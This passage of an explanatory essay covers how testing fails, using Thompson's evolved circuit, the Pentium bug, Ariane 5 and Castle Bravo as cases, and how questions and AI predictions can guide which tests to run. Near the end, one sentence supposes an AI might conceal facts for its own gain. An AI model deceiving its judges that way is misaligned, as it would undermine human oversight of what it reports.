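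Thompson then found that the circuit worked less well when he held certain parts of the chip at a fixed value, even though no wiring connected those parts to the output. The circuit evidently relied on physical effects that a wiring diagram does not show. Its performance also dropped when he moved the same configuration to another area of the chip, and it worked reliably only within a temperature range of about 10°C.

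The circuit had passed its original test, but it had come to depend on the conditions of that test. The algorithm produced no explanation of this, but people could still have asked what had stayed the same in every trial. The piece of silicon and the approximate temperature were among those constants, and identifying them would have suggested the two tests that exposed the weakness.

### Where testing runs out

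Some failures are too rare for testing to find. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes gave slightly wrong answers when dividing. A few missing entries in a lookup table caused the error. Intel estimated that an ordinary spreadsheet user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years, and IBM that it could happen every 24 days. The estimates differed because the companies made different assumptions about which numbers people divide and how often. Intel eventually offered replacements and set aside $475 million to cover the cost. Chip makers have since used formal proof much more to check arithmetic circuits.

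The problem is worse when even one failure would be a disaster. Aviation regulators generally want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Companies can't demonstrate this just by running the system, so they also have to rely on backup systems, tests of individual parts and analysis of the design.

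To test for slow effects, engineers often use heat to speed up ageing. If a chemical reaction doubles in speed with every 10°C, 1,000 hours at 40°C above the normal temperature produce as much of that reaction as 16,000 hours of ordinary use, or nearly two years. This works only if the heat speeds up whatever will eventually cause the failure, so it would not have exposed the harm from leaded petrol.

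A test can also fail to match how people will use an artifact. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight in 1996. Its guidance software included code from the earlier Ariane 4. Ariane 4's successful flights were evidence that the code worked on that rocket, but Ariane 5 built up sideways speed much faster, and a number in the software became too large for the space reserved for it. The official inquiry found that nobody had tested the guidance unit with Ariane 5's expected flight path.

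Finally, a test can itself do permanent harm. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, in a test known as Castle Bravo. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers had predicted, and radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The test revealed the designers' mistake only by causing this harm. The same concern applies to releasing a self-spreading program or a living organism, or to publishing plans like those for the fusion generator. In such cases people need to learn as much as they can from simulations, contained trials and analysis before they do anything they cannot undo.

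### Using questions to choose tests

These failures suggest that questioning can help most when it leads to a test, because the result does not depend on whether the person or AI that answered was honest. A question such as "What is different about the new rocket's flight path?" can lead to such a test. When nobody yet suspects a particular problem, the guide words that chemical engineers use can do the same.

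The Claude experiment shows that an AI's answers can make testing more efficient. In the three main campaigns, the AI ranked 30 designs in each of 41 lists. If the laboratories had measured only the top five in each list, they would have tested 205 designs instead of 1,230 and still found a binder for 13 of the 14 targets that had one. However, the ranking concerned binding, which the laboratories already knew they wanted to measure, and was not meant to identify side effects.

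The AI gave its ranking before the laboratories reported, so their measurements also tested the ranking. A judge can do the same with other artifacts by asking the AI for predictions before a test and comparing them with the result. If the AI predicts a circuit's behaviour well at several new temperatures, there is some reason to trust its forecast for the next one. If its predictions fail, the judge knows to rely more on measurement. Good predictions about routine conditions are weaker evidence that the AI will be right about rare ones, or truthful about facts it might gain by concealing.

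Letting the maker choose all the tests is as risky as letting it write the questions for its own review. Even an honest maker may fail to test for conditions it overlooked when designing. Independent critics, users and specialists can add tests based on knowledge the maker lacks or left out.

The consequences of a wrong answer also depend on how the question is worded. If the judge asks how a design might fail and the AI names a danger that does not exist, the result is usually one unnecessary test. If the judge asks whether the design is safe and the AI wrongly says yes, the judge may skip the test that would have found the danger.
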